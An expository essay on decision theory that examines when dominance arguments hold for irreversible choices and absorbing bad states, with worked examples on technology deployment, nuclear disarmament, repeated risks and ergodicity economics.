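# Dominance arguments and irreversible choices: deciding when an option can lead to a bad state with no way out

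## Dominance, absorbing states and irreversible choices

In decision theory, a dominance argument recommends an option because it does at least as well as the alternative whatever happens. Such arguments are attractive because they need no probabilities. Two people who disagree about how dangerous a new technology is can apparently both accept that it is fine to go ahead because one can always stop later. They can apparently also accept that it is better to hold off because one can always go ahead later. These two arguments cannot both be right about the same technology. Dominance arguments usually go wrong when an option can lead to a bad state that nobody can get out of. Environmental economists and lawyers have long dealt with such choices over forests and species, and the same questions now come up about advanced AI.

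### Acts, states and outcomes

Since Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), decision theorists have usually described a choice in terms of acts, states of the world and outcomes. Acts are the things the chooser can do. States are the facts that the chooser does not control and is unsure about. Outcomes are what an act leads to in a given state. A payoff table has a row for each act and a column for each state, and each cell holds a number for how good the outcome is.

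Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The boat may or may not be seaworthy. Living on it is worth 200 if it is and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. To compare the two acts, one multiplies each outcome's value by the probability of its state and adds up the results:

EU(act) = p(state 1) × u(outcome 1) + p(state 2) × u(outcome 2) + …

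This sum is the act's expected value, or its expected utility if the numbers measure how desirable the outcomes are to the chooser. If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, living on it has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying at home.

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) supplies an example in its table about going for a stroll. A stroll without an umbrella is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. It therefore dominates a rather artificial act that leaves the walker wet and miserable in any weather. It does not dominate taking the umbrella, which is fairly comfortable in either weather and so better if it rains.

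To apply dominance, the chooser only has to rank the outcomes within each column, whereas expected value also depends on the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the best outcome's number from 5 to 10 raises the second average to 5, even though the ranking of all four outcomes stays the same. A dominance relation is unaffected by any renumbering that preserves the ranking.

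Stochastic dominance lies between dominance and expected value. It depends only on the chance of each outcome, not on which state produces it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching or exceeding every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. Suppose that, on the toss of a fair coin, bet A pays 20 on heads and 10 on tails, while bet B pays 10 on heads and 15 on tails. A does not dominate B, because B pays more on tails. But A stochastically dominates B, because it gives at least as high a chance of paying any given sum or more, and only A can pay 20.

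*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) proves that a stochastically dominant option always has at least as high an expected value as its rival. However, an option with a higher expected value is not always dominant. The boat has a higher expected value than staying at home, but only an even chance of reaching 100, which staying at home is certain to reach. *Loss Aversion and State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* (2024) shows that, for two options over the same list of returns, one stochastically dominates the other exactly when it has the higher expected utility on every way of valuing the returns, within the family the paper studies, that puts larger returns above smaller ones. This makes stochastic dominance a firm basis for a choice, because people with quite different tastes would agree on it.

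Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, thinks the case for rejecting stochastically dominated options is considerably stronger than the case for always maximising expected value. The dominance principle leaves attitudes to risk almost entirely open, so it seems to settle few choices, but Tarsney argues that it settles more when the chooser is sufficiently unsure about everything else that contributes to the total value of the world.

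### Bad states with no way out

The boat example treats the choice as one-time. When choices follow one another, it also matters which options each one leaves for the next.

An absorbing bad state is a bad condition that no later choice can leave. A gambler who has lost everything and has nobody to borrow from is in one, at least as far as the game goes. (The word "state" has a second meaning here. Whether the boat is seaworthy is a state of the world, a fact the chooser is unsure about. Being at the bottom of the sea is a state in the new sense, a condition in which the boat can end up.)

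The hazard rate is the chance per period of entering an absorbing bad state, given that this has not yet happened. If a boat that is afloat today has a 2% chance of sinking within a year, its hazard rate is 2% a year.

An irreversible choice removes options that would otherwise have been open later, or makes them very hard to take. For example, selling the only boat on an island is irreversible for someone who cannot get another. Such a choice may turn out well or badly, so it does not always lead to an absorbing bad state.

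### Degrees of irreversibility

In a literal sense, every choice is irreversible. Someone who plays tennis instead of working cannot get the afternoon back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, uses this example to argue that whether an act is irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes it. If a government builds a highway in May, nothing can change what happened to the land in May, though a later government can still remove the road. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility may lie on a continuum, and that the useful question is what it would cost to reverse an effect.

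Some losses are physically final. No amount of spending can bring back a dead person, or a language after its last speaker has died. Other losses are reversible in principle but too expensive to reverse in practice. People can restore a forest, but sometimes only at a prohibitive price. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) puts the melting of the Greenland ice sheet in this category, since it would be perfectly reversible with unlimited time and resources but is irreversible from humanity's point of view. There are also changes that people could undo but don't. Pols and Romijn give the example of a law with no expiry date. A later government might repeal it, but they argue that policy-makers should evaluate it as they would any other permanent change.

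These three kinds of irreversibility can be treated alike in a payoff table, because a bad state is absorbing for the purposes of the choice if nobody will in fact leave it within the period that matters. But they require different evidence. Physics or biology may establish that a loss is physically final. Showing that reversal costs too much requires an estimate of the costs and of who might bear them. The claim that people could reverse a change but never will is a political forecast, and probably the easiest of the three to get wrong.

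A change can also be irreversible for one party and reversible for another. Pols and Romijn propose calling a change irreversible for a party if its effects will probably outlast that party, if the party lacks the means to undo them and cannot acquire those means, and if the change destroys something without a substitute or creates something without an equivalent. Tanzania's 99-year land leases to foreign investors may be reversible for the country but are irreversible for the smallholders who farmed the land. Whether "we can always stop later" is true likewise depends on who "we" are, since a government may be able to stop something that a single company cannot.

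Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the environmental literature in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found that 74.7% of the articles that made substantive use of these terms did not explicitly define them. Some authors used "irreversibility" to mean an absolute end, others a change that lasts on some chosen scale of time or space. *Approaching Irreversibility in Global Nuclear Politics* reports that different actors in disarmament politics have also used the word in conflicting ways.

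Irreversibility is not bad in itself. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein remarks, but people don't take special precautions against it. Education is also irreversible, and it usually benefits the person who receives it.

### Catastrophe and inescapable catastrophe

How bad a loss is and whether anyone can recover from it are separate questions. In an earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed a precautionary principle for each. When a harm is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unknown, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

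Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a similar distinction to extreme risks from AI. They name three permanent endpoints: human extinction; irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic means of regaining it. The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a disaster is permanent in this sense, because humanity could still recover from a catastrophe that killed billions, and a large, healthy population could be permanently disempowered.

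The relation between catastrophe and permanent loss is a simple piece of probability. Let Q be the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, stops short of every permanent endpoint. Then

P(catastrophe and permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q).

If we assume, for illustration, a 10% probability of catastrophe and 90% for Q, the result is 1%. Treating every catastrophe as inescapable would overstate this part of the risk tenfold. The total also needs a term for permanent loss without a catastrophe, which could happen if, for instance, people handed one decision after another to automated systems until they could no longer take them back.

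Anyone who claims that a loss is final has to explain what would prevent recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither failure to recover by some date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that a loss is permanent. To claim that civilisation would collapse irreversibly, one has to explain why the surviving societies would never reorganise and rebuild. This standard is demanding, and it seems fair to apply a similar one to people who count on recovery. They should be able to say who would carry it out and with what resources.

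### Three dominance arguments

Three arguments about when to adopt a dangerous technology have the form of a dominance argument.

Waiting can be worse than acting now if the harm becomes irreversible, or very expensive to reverse, in the meantime. Sunstein raises this objection in climate policy, where some people wanted research to come first and heavy spending on emissions cuts only after the evidence of harm was clearer. Their position is a version of the argument that waiting can do no worse than acting now, because it keeps every option open and the chooser will know more later.

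The argument for deploying a technology because one can always stop later depends on stopping still being possible after deployment and still being worth something by then. According to the argument, one keeps the benefits if the technology turns out well, and can switch it off and return to the starting point if it turns out badly.

One argument for deploying a technology is that deploying is better whatever a rival does. Here the columns of the payoff table are the rival's choices. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the reasoning that refusing is therefore the better course. In the case of a technology, the argument is that if the rival holds back, deploying wins an advantage, and if the rival deploys, holding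 back gives up the advantage and leaves the danger in place. A person can accept this argument while agreeing that the technology is dangerous.

### A technology that may be dangerous

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, deploying it yields 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, deploying it leads to an absorbing bad state worth −60 in total. Not deploying it yields 0.

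| | Safe (80%) | Dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying now has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 16 − 12 = 4, slightly higher than the alternative's. The break-even probability is the chance of the bad state at which a risky option and its alternative have equal expected value. Here it is 25%, since 0.75 × 20 = 0.25 × 60.

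Neither option dominates the other, because deploying does better by 20 if the technology is safe and worse by 60 if it is dangerous. Neither option stochastically dominates the other either. Deploying has an 80% chance of yielding at least 20, which never deploying cannot do, but it also has only an 80% chance of yielding at least 0, which never deploying guarantees. Anyone who recommends one option over the other therefore has to rely on the probabilities and the sizes of the payoffs.

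Being able to stop later would make deploying more valuable, but it would not make deploying dominant. Suppose the −60 consists of a loss of 30 in each of two periods, and the chooser could switch the technology off after the first. The bad outcome would then be −30, and deploying would be worth 16 − 6 = 10. But if the technology were dangerous, deploying would still be worse than never deploying. Deploying would dominate only if the dangerous period before the shutdown caused no loss.

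The table is simplified in several ways. The 20% is a deployment risk, the chance that deploying the technology itself leads to the absorbing bad state. The background risk, the hazard rate that remains while nobody deploys, is set to zero, so never deploying is safe. The table has only two columns, although a real technology could be dangerous in many ways and to many degrees. Thoma discusses the philosopher James Joyce's view that such a coarse table is acceptable if the chooser has good reason to think a fully detailed one would lead to the same decision.

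The table also assigns a finite value to an irreversible loss, and some readers will object to that. Standard expected utility theory includes an assumption called Continuity, which implies that however bad an outcome is, one should be willing to risk it for even a modest gain if its probability is small enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the many people who think they would accept no chance of death for $10 would presumably still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

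Finally, the table has only two rows. A chooser who can wait one period before deciding has a third option, whose value depends on what they learn in the meantime.

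## When a dominance argument is valid

Written out in full, a dominance argument has four premises:

1. Which state obtains does not depend on which option the chooser takes.
2. The list of states is complete.
3. Each outcome covers everything that follows from the option, for as long as it matters.
4. The comparison includes every option the chooser could take.

If states do not depend on acts, any two options A and B face the same probabilities, and the difference between their expected values is

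EU(A) − EU(B) = p(state 1) × [u(A, state 1) − u(B, state 1)] + p(state 2) × [u(A, state 2) − u(B, state 2)] + …

If A dominates B, none of the differences in square brackets is negative, so the sum cannot be negative, whatever the probabilities are. The sum is positive if A does better in some state with a nonzero probability. The chooser can therefore do without probabilities, but the proof depends heavily on its premises.

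### Jeffrey's disarmament case

In a draft chapter of *Fundamentals of Bayesian Epistemology*, Titelbaum discusses what he calls a horrible argument, taken from the philosopher Paul Weirich. A student argues that studying for an exam is wasted effort, because it is unnecessary if he is going to pass and useless if he is going to fail. Titelbaum values passing at 20 without studying and 18 with it, and failing at −3 without studying and −5 with it, so not studying is better by 2 in either case. The argument is still bad, because studying affects whether the student passes.

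The best-known example of this mistake is more serious. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed nuclear disarmament in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), whose second edition has a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". In Titelbaum's version, a nation is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will follow its lead. War is worse if both sides have the weapons, and peace is also worse with them because of accidents. Titelbaum suggests these payoffs:

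| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming seems to dominate because it is better by 50 in each column, but arming can still have the higher expected value if, as advocates of deterrence think, nuclear weapons make war much less likely. Suppose the chance of war is 10% if the nation arms and 80% if it disarms. With the same payoffs, arming then has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming has an expected value of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30.

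According to Jeffrey, whom the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes, the argument for the dominant act needs the extra premise that the conditions have the same probabilities whichever act one performs.

In both examples, the dominant act is better than the alternative by a fixed amount g in each column, and the bad column is worse than the good one by a fixed amount D. The advice therefore reverses if the dominant act raises the chance of the bad column by more than g/D, because it then has the lower expected value. This threshold is 2/23, or about 9 percentage points, for the student and 50/100, or 50 points, for the nation. On the deterrence advocate's figures, the increase is 70 points.

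A person could therefore believe in deterrence and still favour disarmament. If disarming raised the chance of war from 10% to only 40%, it would have an expected value of 10 and still be the better choice. Jeffrey considers another reply, that nuclear weapons deter deliberate war but make accidental war more likely. If accidents raised the total chance of war under arming to 40%, arming would have an expected value of −40, worse than the −30 for disarming. Both are good arguments for disarmament, but they depend on estimates of the chance of war, which the dominance argument was supposed to avoid.

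The same mistake is easy to make with a dangerous technology if we label the columns "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" when deployment can affect which one occurs. Suppose deployment brings benefits worth 5 in either case, and a catastrophe is worth −60. Deploying appears to dominate because it adds 5 in each column, but it is the worse choice in expectation if it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 5/60, or about 8 percentage points. Labelling the columns "safe" and "dangerous" avoids the problem, provided that deployment does not affect whether the technology is dangerous.

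### Causal and evidential versions of independence

Savage required acts and states to be independent. Jeffrey instead changed the expected utility formula, multiplying the value of each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. His theory is called evidential decision theory because it evaluates an act partly by what the act is evidence for. In this theory, a dominance argument is valid when learning that one will perform the act would not change the probability of any state.

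Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, so Skyrms (1990) requires states to be outside the decision-maker's influence. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses "dependency hypotheses" as the states. Each specifies completely how the things the decision-maker cares about might depend on what the decision-maker does.

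The two conditions give different results when an act is a symptom of something it doesn't cause. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop cancer. Jeffrey's *Decision* illustrates it with numbers that imply a 9.3% chance of cancer for smokers who continue and 2.5% for those who quit, even though, on this hypothesis, quitting doesn't prevent cancer. A causal decision theorist would accept the argument that a smoker who enjoys smoking should continue, since it is more pleasant with or without the gene. The argument fails the evidential condition because continuing is evidence of having the gene.

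Jeffrey replies that such a smoker is finding out what the gene has already determined, rather than really making a decision. If the smoker learned for certain whether they had the gene, continuing to smoke would not change the chance of cancer under either theory.

In the disarmament case the disagreement matters little, since the worry is that disarming would cause a war. One can make this explicit by replacing "war" and "peace" with hypotheses about how war depends on the choice:

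| | War either way | Peace either way | War only if the nation disarms | War only if the nation arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | −50 | 50 |

The choice no longer affects which column is the true one, so the independence premise holds. But arming does better by 50 in the third column, so disarming does not dominate. The original table hid this possibility by splitting the third column's two outcomes between different columns. One can say either that the states depended on the act or that the list of states was too coarse, and the difference is largely one of description. A column can also represent a rival's choice, and then one has to ask whether the rival will react to what the chooser does.

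### Irreversible choices and complete futures

None of the four premises is about irreversibility. Suppose an islander can sell the only boat on the island for a price that, in every state, is worth more to her than everything she could ever have done with the boat, including trips she doesn't yet know she will want to take. Selling dominates keeping, even though she can never get the boat back. The value of having a boat available later is already counted in the outcome of keeping it, so irreversibility gives no further reason against selling.

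Dominance arguments about irreversible choices tend to go wrong because they leave out later outcomes. Take the technology that yields 10 in each of two periods if it is safe and totals −60 if it is dangerous, and suppose that the danger only appears in the second period. In the first period, deploying yields 10 whether or not the technology is safe, while not deploying yields 0, so deploying dominates if only that period is counted. Over both periods, deploying yields 20 if the technology is safe and −60 if it is dangerous, so it no longer dominates.

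The claim that people can always stop later has a similar weakness. The table has to show the outcomes that deploying and then stopping would actually produce. Suppose this plan yields 20 if the technology is safe and 0 if it is dangerous but people stop it in time. With only these two columns, the plan dominates never deploying, which yields 0 in both. But the technology could also be dangerous and people could try to stop it too late. If the plan yields −60 in that state, it no longer dominates.

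The missing column is the one in which only the proposed option leads to the absorbing bad state. A column in which both options lead there equally soon, with equally bad results, doesn't affect the comparison. People who want to wait can also leave out the column in which the harm becomes irreversible while they wait.

Dominance arguments also often compare too few options. Suppose deploying yields 20 if the technology is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, never deploying yields 0 in both cases, and delaying to make repairs yields 18 if it is safe and 5 if it is dangerous. Deploying dominates never deploying, but this doesn't settle whether to deploy now or delay, since delaying does better if the technology is dangerous. Showing that one option dominates another only rules out the second. To recommend the first, one has to show that it also beats every other option.

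### An option that does better in every state but one

Suppose that an option does better than its alternative by g in every state but one, and worse by L in the remaining state. If p is the probability of the remaining state, the option's expected advantage is

(1 − p) × g − p × L.

This is positive when g > p × (g + L), or in other words when

p < g/(g + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With g = 1 and L = 99, it is 1/100. If there are a hundred equally likely states, an option with these payoffs does better than its alternative in ninety-nine of them but has an expected advantage of zero.

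This case feels like dominance, and I suspect many informal arguments that something is "almost certainly fine" are of this kind. But a small change in p can reverse the advice. At p = 0.5% the expected advantage is 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5. At p = 2% it is 0.98 − 1.98 = −1. Two experts with these estimates agree that the option will very probably turn out well, but one should recommend it and the other should oppose it. It is hard to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance when the event has never happened before.

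When L is much larger than g, the break-even probability is close to g/L, so making the loss ten times as large cuts that probability to about a tenth. With g = 1 and L = 999, it is 0.1%. If the gain varies between the good states, g can stand for its average over them. Some of those gains may be very large, because the option may avoid a bad state with no way out that the alternative can lead to.

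The formula applies to a single choice, but someone who takes the same option every year runs the risk again each year. It also requires a figure for L, how bad an inescapable loss would be, and people who disagree about L will disagree about the break-even probability.

### Any extra chance of the worst outcome

One might hope to rescue the near-dominant option with stochastic dominance, but this doesn't work either.

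Let w be the worst outcome that either option can produce. Suppose that option A leads to w with probability a, that option B leads to it with probability b, and that a is larger than b. Let x be the second-worst outcome. A's chance of yielding x or better is 1 − a, and B's chance is 1 − b. Since a is larger than b, A's chance is the smaller of the two. For A to stochastically dominate B, its chance would have to be at least as high at every level. So A does not stochastically dominate B. (If the outcomes form a continuous range, there may be no second-worst one, but the same argument works at some level just above w.)

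The proof doesn't depend on how large the extra chance is or how good A's other outcomes are. If A adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of the worst outcome and makes every other outcome enormously better, it still fails to dominate. For the same reason, A cannot dominate state by state when the states are independent of the choice.

An option doesn't dominate just because it is safer. With g = 1, L = 99 and p = 0.5%, the risky option has a 99.5% chance of yielding 1, and the safer option has none. The safer option would stochastically dominate only if the risky option had no better chance of reaching any given level of outcome. So the claim that one should never accept an additional chance of ruin for the sake of a gain rests on a view about how much worse ruin is than everything else, or about how cautious one should be, rather than on dominance.

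Two people may reasonably disagree about whether to accept the option without either violating stochastic dominance. At p = 0.5%, someone who puts the loss at 99 will accept it, and someone who puts the loss at 999 will refuse.

### How background uncertainty can restore stochastic dominance

Tarsney shows that the analysis changes when the choice affects only part of what the chooser cares about. For example, a young person choosing a pension fund may care about her total wealth at 65, which also depends on her other assets. Tarsney calls the other part the background payoff. It is independent of both the choice and its outcome, and the total payoff is the sum of the background payoff and the option's own payoff.

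If the background payoff has no lower limit, there is no worst total. The proof above then does not apply, because any total, however low, might result whichever option the person takes.

Tarsney's simplest example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. On its own, it does not stochastically dominate doing nothing, which is certain not to cause a death. Adding a background payoff can change this. For any level x, a successful gamble lifts the total to x or higher if the background was up to two lives short of x, and a failed one pulls the total below x if the background was less than one life above it. The first range is twice as wide as the second. So as long as the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives, the gamble raises the chance of reaching every x, and therefore stochastically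 dominates doing nothing.

Tarsney proves that if the tails of the background distribution fall off no faster than exponentially, an option with a higher expected value than another will stochastically dominate it once the background is spread widely enough. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that whenever one gamble has a higher expected value than another, there is some independent noise that makes the first stochastically dominate the second. Adding independent noise never removes a dominance relation that already holds.

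The spread doesn't have to be very large for ordinary gambles. Tarsney assumes a background with exponential tails and a 95% chance of falling within 500 lives of its centre. An option with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the smaller chance exceeds 25%, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance exceeds about 25.2%. But if the option might save 2,000 lives instead of two, the thresholds are 0.025% and about 0.3%, so dominance requires a probability more than ten times as high. Tarsney regards this as an advantage of the theory, because its verdicts roughly match those of expected value in everyday cases without requiring anyone to stake everything on a tiny chance of an astronomical gain.

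With the same background, the option that gains 1 or loses 99 stochastically dominates its alternative if the chance of the loss is below about 0.73%. The alternative dominates if the chance is above about 1.33%, and neither dominates in between. This range is narrow and includes 1%, the chance at which the two options have equal expected value.

The gap between the break-even probability and the probability needed for dominance is much wider when the loss is large compared with the background uncertainty. With a loss of 1,670, the break-even probability is about 0.06%, but the option dominates only if the chance of the loss is below roughly 0.00003%. A background with heavier tails would narrow this gap. Still, background uncertainty does much less to justify risking a very large loss than a small one, unless the uncertainty is on a similar scale.

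Tarsney argues that background uncertainty is very large for anyone who cares about the total amount of value in the universe. Nobody knows how many beings there are whose welfare matters, and there is no known upper limit on the number of galaxies. Tarsney adds that anyone who gives any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution ends up with heavy tails overall, because the distribution with the heaviest tails accounts for most of the probability far from the centre.

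Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, thinks it is absurd to replace expected value entirely with stochastic dominance, because the comparison would be undefined whenever neither option dominates. He treats dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. Strictly, Tarsney's theory says that both options are permissible when neither dominates. But the theory is very permissive when there is no background uncertainty. As Tarsney acknowledges, it then doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten.

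It is also strange that uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect what a person ought to do here, when it doesn't change which option turns out better. Tarsney admits that this seems implausible at first. The universe may also be infinite, and philosophers have not agreed on how to compare the value of infinite worlds. Tarsney replies that infinite worlds are at least as much of a problem for expected value.

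The independence assumption seems to me the most doubtful one for absorbing bad states. A ruined gambler also loses whatever he would have won in later rounds, and a person who dies loses everything else that would have happened to them. In these cases the rest of the total depends on how the choice turns out. Somebody who values the whole universe can avoid this objection, since human extinction would presumably leave distant galaxies as they were. But for somebody who cares only about people on Earth, there is again a worst outcome, and the earlier proof applies.

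### Having nothing to lose

People sometimes defend a desperate risk by saying they have nothing to lose. This can be a valid dominance argument. If every alternative is certain to lead to the same absorbing bad state, an option with some chance of escape, however small, does better if it works and no worse if it fails. But the argument holds only if every alternative ends as badly and as soon as the failed risk would.

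Suppose a crew on a sinking boat could try to swim to shore. If nobody is coming to rescue them and the remaining hours aboard are worth nothing to them, they should swim. Now suppose they have a 30% chance of being picked up by a passing ship if they stay, and a 20% chance of reaching the shore if they swim. They will probably drown either way, but swimming would give up a 30% chance of survival for a 20% chance. If only survival matters, staying stochastically dominates swimming. If the chance of rescue were only 10%, swimming would stochastically dominate staying. Dominance here depends on which option gives the higher chance of survival, even when both chances are low.

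The time before the end may also have value. Let r be the value of the time that remains if the chooser does nothing, and V the value of success, both measured relative to failing immediately. If the risk succeeds with probability s, taking it has the higher expected value when s × V > r. With r = 20 and V = 100, the chance of success must exceed 20%. A nonzero chance of success, however small, is enough only when r is zero.

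Often the chooser can also take the same risk later. If the crew would be just as likely to reach the shore by setting off three hours from now, they can live those three hours aboard and then swim. Certain death aboard is a reason to swim eventually, but it is a reason to swim now only if waiting makes success less likely or less valuable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and the patient still has to decide when to have the operation.

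The same applies to the claim that a civilisation should deploy a dangerous technology because background risk will destroy it eventually. Even if a civilisation that never deploys the technology will be destroyed, one that waits ten years and deploys it after some of the dangers have been fixed might not be. Other people may also have something to lose, as when a gambler who has lost all his own money plays with a friend's.

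## Small risks taken repeatedly, and learning by trial

The break-even formula for a single choice includes the size of the loss. When someone takes the same risk in every period, most of that loss is what they would have received in later periods. An option can therefore yield more in every period that the chooser survives and still be worse overall.

### The value of a repeated risk

The usual model for a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process. In each period the chooser is in a state s (a condition, as in "absorbing bad state"), takes an action a, and receives a reward r(s, a). The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the chooser reached that state.

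Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor b between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 counts as b if it comes one period later and as b² if it comes two periods later. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted total from that state onwards if the chooser always acts as well as possible. Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, splits this value into a part for now and a part for later:

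V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + b × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The sum is over all possible next states. In words, the value of a state is the highest available total of today's reward and the discounted expected value of tomorrow's state.

Suppose there are only two states, alive and ruined. An option pays r in each period and then leads to ruin with hazard rate p. Ruin is absorbing and worth 0, an assumption that a later section examines. Someone who always takes the option is in the same position in every period they survive, so its value V is the same each time:

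V = r + b(1 − p)V

Solving for V gives

V = r/(1 − b(1 − p)).

With b = 0.97, a safe option that yields 1 per period is worth 1/0.03 = 33.3. An option that yields 1.2 with a 1% hazard rate is worth 1.2/(1 − 0.97 × 0.99) = 1.2/0.0397 = 30.2, about 9% less, even though it yields 20% more per period. To break even, it would have to yield about 1.32.

The hazard works like extra discounting. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses a related device in a proof, treating the discount factor b as the chance that a process continues for another period. The process then lasts 1/(1 − b) periods on average. Under this interpretation, the safe option lasts an average of 33.3 periods, and a 1% hazard cuts that to 25.2. An extra 0.2 per period does not make up for losing eight periods.

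For the risky option to break even, its reward must exceed the safe one's by a fraction bp/(1 − b), which depends heavily on how much the chooser cares about the future:

| Discount factor | Safe option paying 1 | Option paying 1.2 with a 1% hazard | Reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.09 |
| 0.97 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 1.32 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 60.3 | 1.99 |

Two people who agree about the hazard and the rewards can still disagree about the choice, because the more patient one has more to lose.

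With b = 0.97, taking the risk even once is not worthwhile, because it gains 0.2 but brings a 1% chance of losing a future worth 0.97 × 33.3 = 32.3, an expected loss of 0.32. The break-even hazard rate is 0.2/32.3, or about 0.62%, whether the chooser takes the risk once or in every period. The chooser faces the same position each period, so any reason to take the risk today applies equally tomorrow.

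### What the survivors' results leave out

If the hazard rate is a constant p per period, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, this chance is about 90% over 10 periods and about 37% over 100.

If the hazard rate changes, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each period. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) points out that this product shrinks to zero if the hazard never falls below some fixed positive level. It can stay above zero if the hazard falls fast enough. For example, if the hazard is 1% in the first period and halves each period after that, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2%. It therefore matters a great deal whether experience makes an activity safer or only makes people used to it.

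Suppose a thousand people take the option paying 1.2 for 100 periods and another thousand take the safe one. Ignoring discounting, each cautious person ends up with 100. About 366 of the risk-takers survive, with 120 each. Anyone who compares only survivors will find every risk-taker 20% ahead of every cautious person. The other 634 received about 51 on average before their ruin, and including them brings the risk-takers' average down to 76.

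Even a complete count can mislead if it stops too early. Over the first 38 periods, the risky option has the higher average total, although nearly a third of the people who took it are ruined by then. Most of their losses fall in later periods, which the count leaves out. A small trial may also fail to reveal the danger, since one person who takes the option for 10 periods has a 90% chance of avoiding harm. The same caution applies to one's own record with a deadly risk, because only survivors can look back on a hundred periods of it.

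### Time averages and expected values

The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists have made a related mistake on a much larger scale. A process is ergodic, roughly, if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over time in a single history. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues that many puzzles in economics disappear once we check whether the process involved is ergodic. Ergodicity economics, the programme that grew out of this idea, recommends judging a gamble by how fast the gambler's wealth grows over time.

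*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gambler whose wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40% in each round, with equal chances. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long series of rounds wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the median gambler has about half a percent of the starting amount left, and only about 14% of gamblers are ahead. Expected wealth is still more than 130 times the starting amount, because a few gamblers have enormous fortunes.

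*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) concludes that the burden of proof lies with whoever uses expected values. It accepts that they can be a good approximation when the sample is large enough, as it is for an insurer but not for someone with one fortune to lose. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) suggests that, in many cases, economists could do without utility if they assumed that people optimise how their wealth changes over time.

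Economists reply that expected utility theory does not require people to maximise expected money. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, one round of the gamble changes expected utility by 0.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.6, or about −0.05, so the gambler should refuse. This number is also the gamble's growth rate over time. For gambles that multiply wealth, Peters's rule therefore recommends the same choices as logarithmic utility, and *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* sets out to generalise this correspondence. Economists also allow people to be more or less cautious than logarithmic utility implies.

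The dispute has been heated. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied to Peters in the journal that had published him. The Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) summarises their reply as showing that his work rests entirely on elementary errors. Quiggin (2020), in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, says more mildly that expected utility starts from preferences about uncertainty at a point in time, while Peters starts from how things develop over time.

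The two approaches cannot always be restated in terms of each other. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) considers gambles in which the payment amount is certain but the date is not, and finds that no utility function of wealth makes the two averages agree. The theories can therefore give different advice, but this result does not show which advice is better.

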